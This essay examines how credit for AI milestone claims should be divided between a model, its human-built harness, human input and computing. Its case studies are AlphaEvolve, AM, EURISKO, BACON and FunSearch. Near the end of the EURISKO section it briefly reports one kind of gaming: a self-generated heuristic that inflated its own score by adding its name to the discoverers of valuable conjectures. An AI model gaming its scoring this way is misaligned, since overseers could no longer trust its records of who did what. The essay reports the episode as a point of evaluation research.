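# Apportioning credit between an AI model and its human-built harness in milestone claims

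## What counts as the model, the harness and the human contribution

A milestone claim is a public statement, offered as a sign of progress, that an AI system has done something for the first time, such as earning a medal-level score at a mathematics olympiad or finding a better answer to an open problem. The announcement usually names a single system, but that system combines a trained neural network, the software and instructions that people put around it, and a good deal of computing. Apportioning credit means working out what each of these contributed. Readers use milestones to judge how capable AI models have become, so it matters whether a model solved a problem from its statement alone or filled in one step of a procedure that experts had laid out.

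The *model* is the trained neural network alone. In most recent claims it is a large language model (LLM), a network trained on vast amounts of text and code to produce more of both. The *harness* is everything around the model that turns its outputs into a result, including prompts, tools and checking programs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding systems' source code, defines it the same way, as "everything except the model", and calls the model and harness together an agent.

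The vocabulary is still unsettled. Many people say "scaffold" for harness, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a question about what practitioners meant by the two words. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues that without a reference definition, people cannot compare systems or say which design deserves merit. The word "harness" also has two meanings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes an agent harness, which enables a model to act, from an evaluation harness, which sets test tasks and grades the results. The agent harness may deserve part of the credit because it does some of the work being graded.

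### Twenty-six circles in a square

One packing problem is to fit 26 circles, which may differ in size, into a square with sides of length 1 so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. According to Packomania's public table of records, *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, David Cantrell posted packings for every number of circles up to 100 on an internet forum around 2011. For years, the best listed sum for 26 circles was 2.634. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which LLMs repeatedly rewrite computer programs, had reached 2.635.

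People asked the question, and people then had to choose a *formulation*: what object to search for, and how to represent and score it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, describe a packing as a list of 78 numbers, namely two coordinates for each centre and one radius for each circle. Write (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the centre of circle i and rᵢ for its radius. The task is to make the sum of the rᵢ as large as possible while

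- rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle, so that it stays inside the square;
- (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair, so that no two circles overlap.

AlphaEvolve searches over programs that produce the 78 numbers rather than over the numbers themselves. Here too, somebody has to choose what the evolving text represents. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that it can be the solution itself, a function that constructs the solution, or an algorithm that searches for the solution within a time limit. They find that different choices suit different problems.

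Next, a person writes the *evaluator*, a program that scores or checks a candidate answer automatically. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a large study of AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, notes that the user typically provides it. For the circles, a few lines of code test all 325 pairs for overlap, test each circle against the walls and add up the radii. Even a program this small involves choices, such as how much error to allow. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) compares the evaluators in three systems. AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap at all, while those of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, two similar systems that are openly available, allow errors of one ten-millionth and one millionth respectively. A tolerance of one millionth lets every radius grow by half a millionth, which adds about 0.000013 to the total for 26 circles. The record that stood on Packomania in late July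 2026 and the one that replaced it three days later differ by less than half that amount.

People also write the prompt and a starting program. The prompt may contain little guidance or a lot. *SeaEvo* (2026) describes another system in this family. Its prompt for this problem includes hints that dense packings often follow hexagonal patterns, that the edges of the square cause difficulty and that perfect symmetry may not be best. It also includes the score to beat.

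AlphaEvolve's two LLMs, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, come in only at this stage. They receive earlier programs with their scores and write changes to the code. Engineers wrote the *search loop*, ordinary software that draws a program from a database, builds a prompt around it, applies the model's edit, runs the evaluator and stores the result, thousands of times over. At the end, people compare the best packing with the known record and publish it, preferably with coordinates, since records announced without them are hard to reproduce, according to Packomania's log.

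Circle packing needs no *formalization*, the translation of a problem from ordinary language into a language, such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. Arithmetic is enough to check whether a packing is valid. But a claim that no better packing exists would need a proof, and someone would have to state the claim in Lean before a computer could check the proof. A mistake in that statement would result in a correct proof of the wrong claim. Formalizing takes substantial mathematical knowledge, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, and mathematicians increasingly hand it to AI models. We therefore need to check in each case whether a person or a model did it, as with AlphaProof, DeepMind's olympiad system.

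Novikov and colleagues summarize their pipeline by saying that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". This is roughly right but too simple, because a human hint about hexagonal patterns is advice about how. The name "AlphaEvolve" also covers both the model and the loop, which are the two things a reader most wants to tell apart.

### Three kinds of human work, and computing

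"The AI did it" doesn't distinguish between very different kinds of human contribution. Some human work, such as formulating the circle problem and writing the hints, applies to only one problem. A harness built or tuned for a single problem or a narrow family of problems is a *bespoke harness*, and even a small piece of bespoke work can matter a lot. Once the centres of the circles are fixed, finding the best radii is a linear program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves exactly. Gideoni and colleagues put a function that does this into the prompt, which left 52 numbers to search for instead of 78. Sampling programs from the model, without evolution, then gave a packing of 2.63598. Without the function in the prompt, the same method had reached only 2.632, below the old human record. Problem-specific work can also be much more extensive. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*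 (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent significant effort over many months finding the constraints and scoring that would steer it toward valid solutions.

Other human work goes into a system that people can reuse. AlphaEvolve's database, its method of choosing which programs to show the model again and its machinery for running evaluators in parallel work for matrix multiplication as well as circle packing. Engineers build these parts once, so the effort is spread over every later problem. The line between reusable and problem-specific work can be blurry in practice. The starting program that OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve originally used for circle packing already contained a function for finding the best radii, so someone who downloads the "general" system and runs this example also gets problem-specific help.

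Training data and training methods also embody human work. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* that when someone ran OpenEvolve on the 26 circles, the LLM converged on a known optimization method, Sequential Least Squares Programming, and called the version in SciPy, a free library of scientific software. People had devised the method and written the code. The model's contribution was to select it for this problem, presumably because its training data held many examples of such use. Human mathematicians don't get less credit for a theorem because they learned from textbooks, so it seems right to count this kind of human work as part of the model when assessing ability, though it matters separately when deciding whom to cite.

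Computing is a fourth input, separate from human design and model ability. The kind that matters here is *inference compute*, which is used to solve the problem rather than to train the model. Suppose each program a model writes has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of beating the record. With the same model and human design, ten tries have about a 1% chance of producing at least one success, and a thousand tries have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This assumes the evaluator can pick out the successful program, so extra computing is worth buying when the evaluator is cheap and reliable. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) lists inference spending as a separate possible cause of success, alongside added guidance, constraints and chances to repair mistakes. The amounts spent are often not disclosed. Gideoni and colleagues limited every method they ran to $20 per problem,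 but they did not know AlphaEvolve's budget and could say only that it was probably much higher.

### Recognition, ability and reuse

People who argue about credit are often answering different questions. One is whose name goes on the result. Communities settle this by custom, which gives great weight to who published first. Packomania's table of records shows how little publishing first has to do with ability. On 24 July 2026 the table credited the 26-circle record to Yiping Wang, for a packing from the year before. On 27 July the site's own program found a slightly better one, 2.635983. On 1 August the credit went to Haowei Lin, who turned out to have published two weeks earlier. The table's references do not include ShinkaEvolve, although *ThetaEvolve* had credited it with 2.635983 in 2025. Credit of this kind is even harder to assign when the contribution is an idea. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford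 mathematician whose team found a proof in exchanges with a system built on Gemini, asked in Quanta Magazine, "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil first believed that the proof would have come anyway, given enough time, but then was not sure.

A forecaster or a regulator cares more about what the model can do by itself. Every model needs someone to type a prompt and allot some computing, so "by itself" has to mean with a minimal, general harness that the assessor describes. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which tests models and harnesses in different combinations, warns that assessors can overestimate or underestimate a model. A harness with extensive task-specific support may carry out part of the task, making the model look more capable than it is. A harness that the model cannot use well may hide some of its abilities. The answer also depends on when the assessment is made, because of *absorption*,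 the process by which a later model does by itself what an earlier one needed part of a harness to do.

Someone who wants to solve a problem of their own will ask instead whether the whole system works on other problems, and need not care how the work divides inside it. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, recalls that DeepMind could not extend AlphaTensor, its earlier system for matrix multiplication, beyond the problems it started with, but AlphaEvolve's range of successes convinced Davis that it could become a useful tool for certain optimization problems. Circle packing offers a small test of this if the square is changed to a rectangle with the same perimeter. The general-purpose optimization software that Berthold and colleagues use can handle the change by freeing one variable in the formulation, while a packing program that an LLM wrote for the square may need a new round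 of search.

These answers can differ for a single result. A mathematician may deserve most of the recognition for a formulation that, once published, lets a modest model and a reusable loop solve a class of problems.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100 per cent

Credit often has no definite percentage split, such as 60% for the model and 40% for the harness. If a new record counts as 1 and no record as 0, the circle-packing system scores 1 with both its model and its evaluator. Without the model it has no candidates, and without the evaluator it can't separate a good packing from a bad or overlapping one, so removing either drops the score to 0. If each part's credit is the drop in score when it is removed, each gets 100% and the total is 200%. If two models were available and either would have found the packing, removing one would not change the score, so by the same rule neither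 would get any credit. Formulas such as the Shapley value, from game theory, can make the shares total 100%, but only by adopting a convention about fair division.

A *counterfactual contribution* can be well defined as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given part or person. Its size depends on what would have replaced that part or person. Berthold and colleagues gave the 32-circle version of the problem to standard optimization software, with no language model involved, and got 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. So the record didn't require an LLM, although AlphaEvolve's method did. This comparison is not quite clean, because optimization specialists might not have looked at the problem without AlphaEvolve. Berthold and colleagues say that the LLM results helped draw attention to old problems that these specialists had not revisited for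 some time.

Anyone judging a milestone claim can therefore work through a series of steps instead of assigning a single percentage. The assessor starts by listing all the inputs, human and otherwise, because a part can't be tested if it hasn't been identified. The assessor then measures their contributions using ablations and baselines. An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of the system to see how much the result changes, and a *baseline* is a simpler method run on the same problem with the same resources. Next, the assessor tries the harness on other problems to learn whether it is bespoke. The findings then go into a disclosure that outsiders can read and check. Finally, the assessor decides on the discount, which is how much less the milestone shows about the model than the announcement implied.

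## How re-examination changed the credit given to AM, EURISKO and BACON

People were arguing about who deserves credit for a machine's discoveries long before large language models. In the 1970s and early 1980s, three programs became known for making discoveries: AM in mathematics, EURISKO in a war game and several other fields, and BACON in physics and chemistry. None contained a trained neural network. People wrote the starting rules by hand, so the credit has to be divided between what each program did when it ran and what its authors put into it or did alongside it. Later readers gave a good deal more of the credit to the people, and in two of the cases much of this reassessment came from the program's own author.

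### AM and the language it was written in

Douglas Lenat wrote AM at Stanford and described it in a 1976 doctoral thesis. AM began with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, according to *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988). It specialized, generalized and combined these to reach the natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers. It also produced, only as a conjecture, the statement that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way.

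AM stored each concept as a record with slots for details such as its definition, examples and estimated worth. It also kept an agenda of small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, each with a priority. The program repeatedly took the top task and ran the heuristics (hand-written rules of thumb) that applied to that task's concept. The heuristics filled in slots, created new concepts or added tasks to the agenda. If the top task's priority fell too low, a separate group of rules suggested new tasks. Lenat counted 243 heuristics in all. Some proposed things to try, while others scored the results for interest, so Lenat's rules determined what counted as interesting.

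It would be remarkable if a loop this simple could rediscover arithmetic from general advice, and Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, were less sure that anyone knew what the program did. They compared the thesis's general account of AM with its detailed listing of the rules and found the techniques obscure, however impressive the performance.

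Lenat conceded many of the details. The program often combined rules that worked together into one large piece of code, so the 243 heuristics in the thesis were more like 150 in the program, some of them very big. The printed list also left out some of the conditions under which rules applied. Lenat maintained that the main loop was as simple as the thesis described, that the complexity was in the rules, and that the pieces of code he had called "hacks" dealt with writing Lisp programs and were not specific to mathematics. The claim about the hacks matters most for credit, because if hidden code had steered AM towards the primes, the result would have been Lenat's. Readers could not check this claim from the thesis alone, so an auditor needs the code as well as the paper.

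Much of AM's power turned out to come from the obscure parts. AM represented mathematical concepts as short Lisp programs and made new concepts by editing them. For example, a program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest, until the lists run out. Deleting the comparison of first items is a crude edit, but the resulting program tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to counting.

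In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown answered the critics with an explanation based on this fit between Lisp and elementary mathematics. Lenat had already reported in *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983) that the same kinds of edit almost always produced useless rules when he applied them to heuristics written in Lisp. This works as a rough ablation because the editing method stayed the same while the subject changed. Some of AM's credit therefore belongs to the choice of Lisp, and to John McCarthy, who had designed the language with close ties to the foundations of mathematics.

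Lenat was just as frank about AM's starting concepts, which included the "bag", a collection in which repeated items count. A set containing 2 and 2 is the same as the set containing 2, but a bag keeps both copies, which are needed to represent 2 + 2. Lenat wrote that, for this reason, one could attach little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic. He warned that a program that starts with the representation a mature field has settled on will give misleading evidence about how discovery works.

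Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed. Haase judged Lenat less harshly, noting that AI researchers usually dropped a project after a handful of examples, and that Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems were fairly unusual. Haase also did some of the missing work by building CYRANO, a reimplementation of EURISKO that got from operations on sets to the concept of number. This is good evidence that Lenat's result was not a fluke, but CYRANO also started from set theory, so it does not settle the question about representation.

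### EURISKO and the 60/40 split

Lenat designed EURISKO to overcome AM's main limitation, its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. EURISKO represented each heuristic as a concept with dozens of small slots, which the program could examine and modify. The project's most famous result came from Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in July 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and a very different fleet from the same program won again in 1982. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament.

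In his 1983 paper, Lenat is unusually open about what he supplied. He added 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, damage, ship design and the running of a battle. He also gave the program a respectable starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge weapon, and operators for changing the fleet. EURISKO then made variants and simulated battles between them. After each battle, it listed the differences between the two fleets, proposed rules that would have favoured the winner and tested those rules against earlier battles. The surviving rules guided the next round of changes.

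EURISKO's 1981 fleet looked odd to experienced players. It had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, while most entrants brought about 20 big ships. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed only 5, but after four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1. Some of the best ideas came by accident. For example, a tiny unarmoured "lifeboat" in an otherwise awful fleet proved impossible to hit, so EURISKO adopted a rule to include one.

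Each morning, after EURISKO had used about twelve hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those that he understood and liked. EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of computing on the game by the time he wrote, so at that rate he stepped in about a hundred times. He concluded that "the final crediting of the win should be about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO".

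The figure is often remembered without the rest of the sentence, in which Lenat adds that neither he nor the program could have won alone. He credits EURISKO with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognizing the significance of most of them. He credits himself with recognizing the significance of the rest, and with catching errors that EURISKO would have corrected only after wasting a great deal of time. The number 60 cannot be derived from this account and is an honest guess by the person best placed to make one.

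Comparing runs with and without the morning cull would have been a better measurement, but Lenat reports no such comparison for Traveller. He does report a comparison on a different point, using a simulation of evolving animals, which made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. This is evidence that the heuristics mattered, but it doesn't show how much the person choosing among them contributed.

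Lenat also contributed during play. In the 1981 final, he explained to the opponent how the fleet could use the unhittable ship that EURISKO had found. If the fleet were losing, it could leave that ship in front, withdraw the others for repairs and start the battle again, for as long as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

The win is evidence of a narrower ability than "beat the best human players" suggests. Lenat describes the discoveries as loopholes in the rules with little application to real naval design. Under the 1981 rules, for instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Finding this took real search in a space that few people had explored. But the program could search that space only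 because the rules were complete enough to simulate and Lenat had typed them in.

In other fields, people shaped the results both before and after the search. When EURISKO worked on three-dimensional computer chips, it quickly produced the MOSFET, a standard type of transistor. Lenat explains that such devices were short sentences in the language he and his colleagues had defined for it. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, then decided the language was too detailed, and the team moved to a coarser one. In mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later confirmed those ratings. Lenat also tidied most of its number theory by hand, for example by replacing a valid but slow factoring algorithm with a fast one. Anyone assessing such a result needs to see the work before Lenat tidied it, along with the other 800 concepts.

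Popular accounts tend to favour the machine. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* quotes the 60/40 passage at length, but its title suggests that the program deserves more credit than the passage gives it.

### BACON and the two columns

BACON is a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues built to find laws in numerical data. For a relation between two quantities, Langley and Zytkow give three rules:

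- if X increases as Y increases, define the ratio X/Y and look at its values;
- if X increases as Y decreases, define the product XY and look at its values;
- if X is nearly constant, propose that it always has this value.

BACON treats each quantity it defines like an original one, so the rules can build on their own results. This is enough to reach Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The table uses modern values, with the Earth's distance and year as the units.

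| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P increase together, so the first rule defines the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the second rule multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the second rule applies again and multiplies them to get D³/P². The values of D³/P² are nearly constant, so the third rule yields the proposed law.

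The derivation takes three multiplications or divisions, so much of Kepler's work may already have been in the table. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter raised this objection in 1992. In passages from their paper excerpted in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, they point out that Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, while BACON received only two relevant columns. They accuse its designers of inadvertent hindsight and say that the program works only in "a world of hand-picked, pre-structured data". Even the choice of distance from the Sun as the first column depends on the earlier discovery that the planets orbit the Sun.

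BACON's defenders have several replies, some published before 1992. Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that this version could detect and ignore irrelevant variables, so not every column had to matter. Simon also tested whether the remaining step, getting from the columns to the formula, was as trivial as it looks. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), he and Yulin Qin gave fourteen people figures equivalent to Kepler's, without saying what they measured. Four found the law and a fifth came very close. The step is evidently too hard for most people, but it can be done without knowing any astronomy. The experimenters had again chosen the columns, though, so the result supports crediting BACON with finding the formula but leaves the credit for choosing the columns with people.

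The defence I find in BACON's handling of heat is stronger.

When someone mixes two substances at different temperatures, the final temperature depends on what the substances are, but a name such as "mercury" cannot go into an equation. BACON gave each substance a number, taken from the slope of a law it had already found: 1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol. At first these numbers fitted by definition. They became informative when BACON changed the other substance and the same numbers still fitted. Physicists call this quantity specific heat, and people had not included it in the variables they gave BACON.

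*Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen* (2021), a Dutch reassessment, distinguishes BACON's descriptive ambition, to explain how discoveries happen, from its normative one. BACON leaves out too much to explain what Kepler did, but it works as a method for finding a formula once somebody has chosen the quantities. A fair announcement would include that condition. The same condition applies to FunSearch, a much later DeepMind system whose users write a program skeleton for a language model to complete.

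People also decided where BACON's search would end by setting its tolerance for variation. In Langley and Zytkow's example of falling bodies, the values in the last column range from 9.75 to 9.83, and the program accepts them as constant. A stricter tolerance would have made it search for a more complicated law, and a much looser one could have stopped it too early. Langley and Zytkow also acknowledge that users told BACON which quantities to vary and suggested the values, and that the program did not choose new experiments based on its observations. Its successor, FAHRENHEIT, took over a little of this work by testing more extreme values until a law failed, then narrowing down the point of failure.

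### The source code resurfaces

For decades, hardly anyone could check AM or EURISKO directly, and Lenat said he had kept no copies. Stanford's library does hold a printout of AM from December 1975, catalogued as Lenat (1975), *AM coding in Interlisp*. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer searched a public archive of old Stanford files for the file names given in the thesis. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the search found both programs, along with files related to Traveller. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password while he was alive. Another user has since run EURISKO in Medley, a modern revival of the Interlisp system, "with almost no changes".

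Reproducing EURISKO's 1981 win would require a running program, its state before each morning's cull, and a record of what Lenat removed or rewarded. One of the main AM files in the archive is much newer than the others and may not match the program that the thesis describes.

EURISKO's own records could help apportion credit, because each concept has a slot naming its creator, either the person who typed it in or the heuristic that produced it. The entry for the energy gun, for example, names Lenat and dates from 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. With a complete saved copy, an auditor could count how many concepts came from people and how many from heuristics. The count would need checking, though, because EURISKO could alter its own records. Lenat eventually found that one of its first new heuristics had reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list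 of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared.

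## Listing the human inputs to FunSearch's cap set record

An audit of EURISKO has to rely on Lenat's memory and an incomplete archive. FunSearch, from December 2023, is a better subject for a full inventory because the code people wrote for it, its settings and several ablations are public. The case is useful for learning how to take an inventory, but it is a poor guide to current models because FunSearch's language model dates from 2023 and mathematicians have since gone well past its best bound.

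Google DeepMind (2023) announced that FunSearch had, in some settings, "discovered the largest cap sets ever found". The technical paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), describes two separate cap set records, and people contributed much more to one than to the other.

### The cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of n numbers that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero. The vectors are added position by position modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0 and 4 counts as 1. Geometrically, this means that no three points in the set lie on a line. For n = 2, the vectors (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) add up to (3,3), which counts as (0,0), so a cap set cannot contain all three. The largest cap set for n = 2 has four points.

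Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to n = 6, where it is 112. For n = 8 there are 6,561 vectors, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512.

The other record is a lower bound on how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the capacity C is the value that cₙ^(1/n) approaches as n increases. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another gives a cap set in a higher dimension, so any single cap set gives a lower bound on C. The 512-point set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is below the 2.2180 that Fred Tyrrell had already proved in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022). FunSearch raised Tyrrell's bound to 2.2202 by a different method, which needed far more human mathematics. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the increase closed about 0.4%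 of the gap.

### The loop and the part left to the model

For the 512-point record, people wrote an evaluator that counts the points in a finished cap set and a short program, the skeleton, that builds one. The skeleton is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back:

1. Ask a function called "priority" to score each of the 6,561 vectors.
2. Add the vector with the highest score to the cap set.
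3. Rule out every vector that would complete a line. If c is already in the set and v is new, the third point on their line is −c − v, modulo 3.
4. Repeat until no vectors are left.

The model writes only the priority function, starting from a version that scores every vector 0. The skeleton returns a valid cap set whatever scores the function gives, so a bad function results in a small set rather than an invalid one.

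To build a prompt, FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions, puts the lower-scoring one first, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the heading of an empty version 2 for the model to complete. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, describes this as a genetic algorithm in which the model supplies the mutations, and writes that nobody tells the model what problem it is working on. This is probably a little too strong, because the starting function in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) has a one-line description that mentions adding a vector to "the cap set". But the model never saw the skeleton, the greedy algorithm that would use its output. Davis concludes that even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have had no opportunity to use it here. Success with this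 harness is therefore weak evidence for or against the model's mathematical ability.

FunSearch keeps its programs in ten separate populations, called islands, to prevent one mediocre idea from dominating the search. Every four hours it discards the programs on the five islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island. Within an island it favours programs that score well and are short. None of this is specific to cap sets, and the same loop with a different skeleton also found rules for packing items into bins.

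Each result took on the order of a million programs. The FunSearch paper estimates that repeating one of its two-million-program experiments with an open model would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

Even at this scale, only 4 of 140 runs found a 512-point cap set. At that rate, a team that stopped after ten runs would have had about a 75% chance of finding none, and it would have needed 24 runs for an even chance of finding one. If each run had cost as much as the published estimate, all 140 would have cost between $112,000 and $196,000. Reporting only that FunSearch found the set makes the system sound much more dependable than it was.

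Later systems have done better. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, found a 512-point set in 3 of 5 runs. But they reused FunSearch's problem specification and added a hint to the prompt that the score depends on relationships such as the one between an entry and the entry at the same position counted from the other end of the vector. FunSearch's winning program had used this relationship, and the FunSearch researchers had pointed it out. One system's finding can thus become a human input to the next, so the difference between the two success rates can't be attributed to the search loops alone.

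### What the authors said about credit

Romera-Paredes and colleagues make fairly modest claims about the model. They call it the "creative core" of FunSearch, but in their discussion they describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They write that most of its suggestions improve only marginally on the programs already in the population. They also found that performance tended to improve significantly when people supplied a skeleton, and that the results were "not too sensitive" to the choice of model, provided it had been trained on enough code.

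The ablations mostly support these statements, but they are small. They cover one task, a search for a set of 3,003 vectors called I(15, 10), which belongs to the capacity record. The complete system with Google's Codey model found the full set in 2 of 5 runs. With StarCoder, an open model, it found the full set in none of 5, although the sets it did find were large enough to beat Tyrrell's bound. If the model made no difference and two successes fell at random among the ten runs, both would be Codey runs 22% of the time. The experiment is therefore consistent with "not too sensitive" but could easily have missed a real difference.

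Replacing the model altogether had a much clearer effect. The FunSearch team substituted a program that made random edits to the code, tuned so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best functions. After more than 50 million programs, it never came within 240 vectors of the full set. Davis reports from correspondence with the team that the best Codey run started 1,161 vectors short, was 468 short after 840 calls and 75 short after 88,548, and needed about 1.7 million calls to finish. The model's ability to produce plausible code evidently made the early search very fast. The team was nonetheless surprised by how well random edits did, and credits the skeleton and the evolutionary loop for it.

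Removing the skeleton also hurt performance. No run found the full set, and the average score was far lower. Even this test understates the human contribution, because the version "without" a skeleton still used a human-written greedy procedure. The model had to write code that put all the candidate vectors in order, and the procedure then went through the list and discarded the invalid ones.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that the part they left to the model, here the priority function, is usually the hardest to come up with. Davis thinks a good new skeleton is much harder to devise than a good priority function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues have the better case for the 512-point set, since any competent programmer could write that skeleton and nobody had found the priority function. Davis's argument applies better to the capacity record, for which people had to prove a theorem before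 they could write the skeleton.

### How the capacity bound rose from 2.2180 to 2.2202

The route to a better bound was already there. Yves Edel had shown in 2004 how to combine small cap sets into very large ones, using an *admissible set* as the recipe for combining them. An admissible set is a collection of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s that satisfies two conditions:

- every vector has the same number w of non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same positions;
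- for any three vectors there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in some order.

The name I(n, w) means a full-size admissible set, with one vector of length n for every possible choice of w positions. A larger recipe can give a better bound. Take I(15, 10), with its 3,003 vectors. The formula that Zhai and colleagues give turns it into a cap set in dimension 450, of size

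3,003 × (12 × 5 × 112⁴)⁵ × (112⁵)¹⁰.

The 450th root of this number, 2.2195, is the new lower bound. The numbers 12 and 112 come from six-dimensional cap sets that people had found decades earlier. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, therefore say that FunSearch found improved admissible sets to use in Edel's and Tyrrell's framework.

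FunSearch first looked for admissible sets with no further help and found I(12, 7), which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within a group left a vector's score unchanged. To see the pattern more clearly, they ran FunSearch again with a slightly different score that rewarded programs whose priorities described the set more tightly. They then checked that the set itself had the symmetry, which did not follow from the program.

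The authors guessed that large symmetric sets might exist in higher dimensions too, and rewrote the skeleton to search only for those. The new skeleton represents each group of three entries by one of seven codes and lists 35 forbidden combinations. The authors also proved that any collection of codes obeying the skeleton's rules expands into a valid admissible set. For n = 24, restricting the search to symmetric sets reduced the number of candidate vectors from about 282 billion to under 6 million, counting vectors with any number of non-zero entries. FunSearch then found I(15, 10), for a bound of 2.2195, and a partial set with n = 24 and 237,984 vectors, for a bound of 2.2202.

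| Stage | Bound | Increase | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrrell's record | 2.2180 | | |
| Search without the symmetry | 2.2184 | 0.0004 | 18% |
| Symmetric search, n = 15 | 2.2195 | 0.0011 | 50% |
| Symmetric search, n = 24 | 2.2202 | 0.0007 | 32% |

The first search, run before people found the symmetry, produced 18% of the increase, and the other 82% came afterward. The paper's claim that the increase was the largest in 20 years depends on that later gain, because the first search's 0.0004 was smaller than Tyrrell's 0.0006 improvement on Edel.

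The percentages do not divide the credit into 18% for the machine and 82% for the people, because people found the symmetry in a program that FunSearch had written, and FunSearch did the searching both before and after that human step. Fewer than 1% of full-size I(12, 7) sets have the symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one, so the program was an unusually good place to look. Davis names Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team and an expert on cap sets, as the person who spotted the symmetry, and gives him 99.99% of the credit for this exchange. That seems too high, given that the system had produced something rare in a readable form. But people recognized the pattern, guessed that it would extend and proved that the new search was sound.

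The FunSearch paper compares FunSearch with a SAT solver, a standard program for finding values that satisfy a list of logical constraints, which Tyrrell had also used. The solver reached I(11, 7) with Tyrrell's hand-made constraints, and FunSearch reached I(15, 10) with the symmetry. The paper reports no run in which the solver had the symmetry as well, which would help to separate the contributions. If the solver then reached I(15, 10), most of the later increase would depend on the symmetry and little on the language model.

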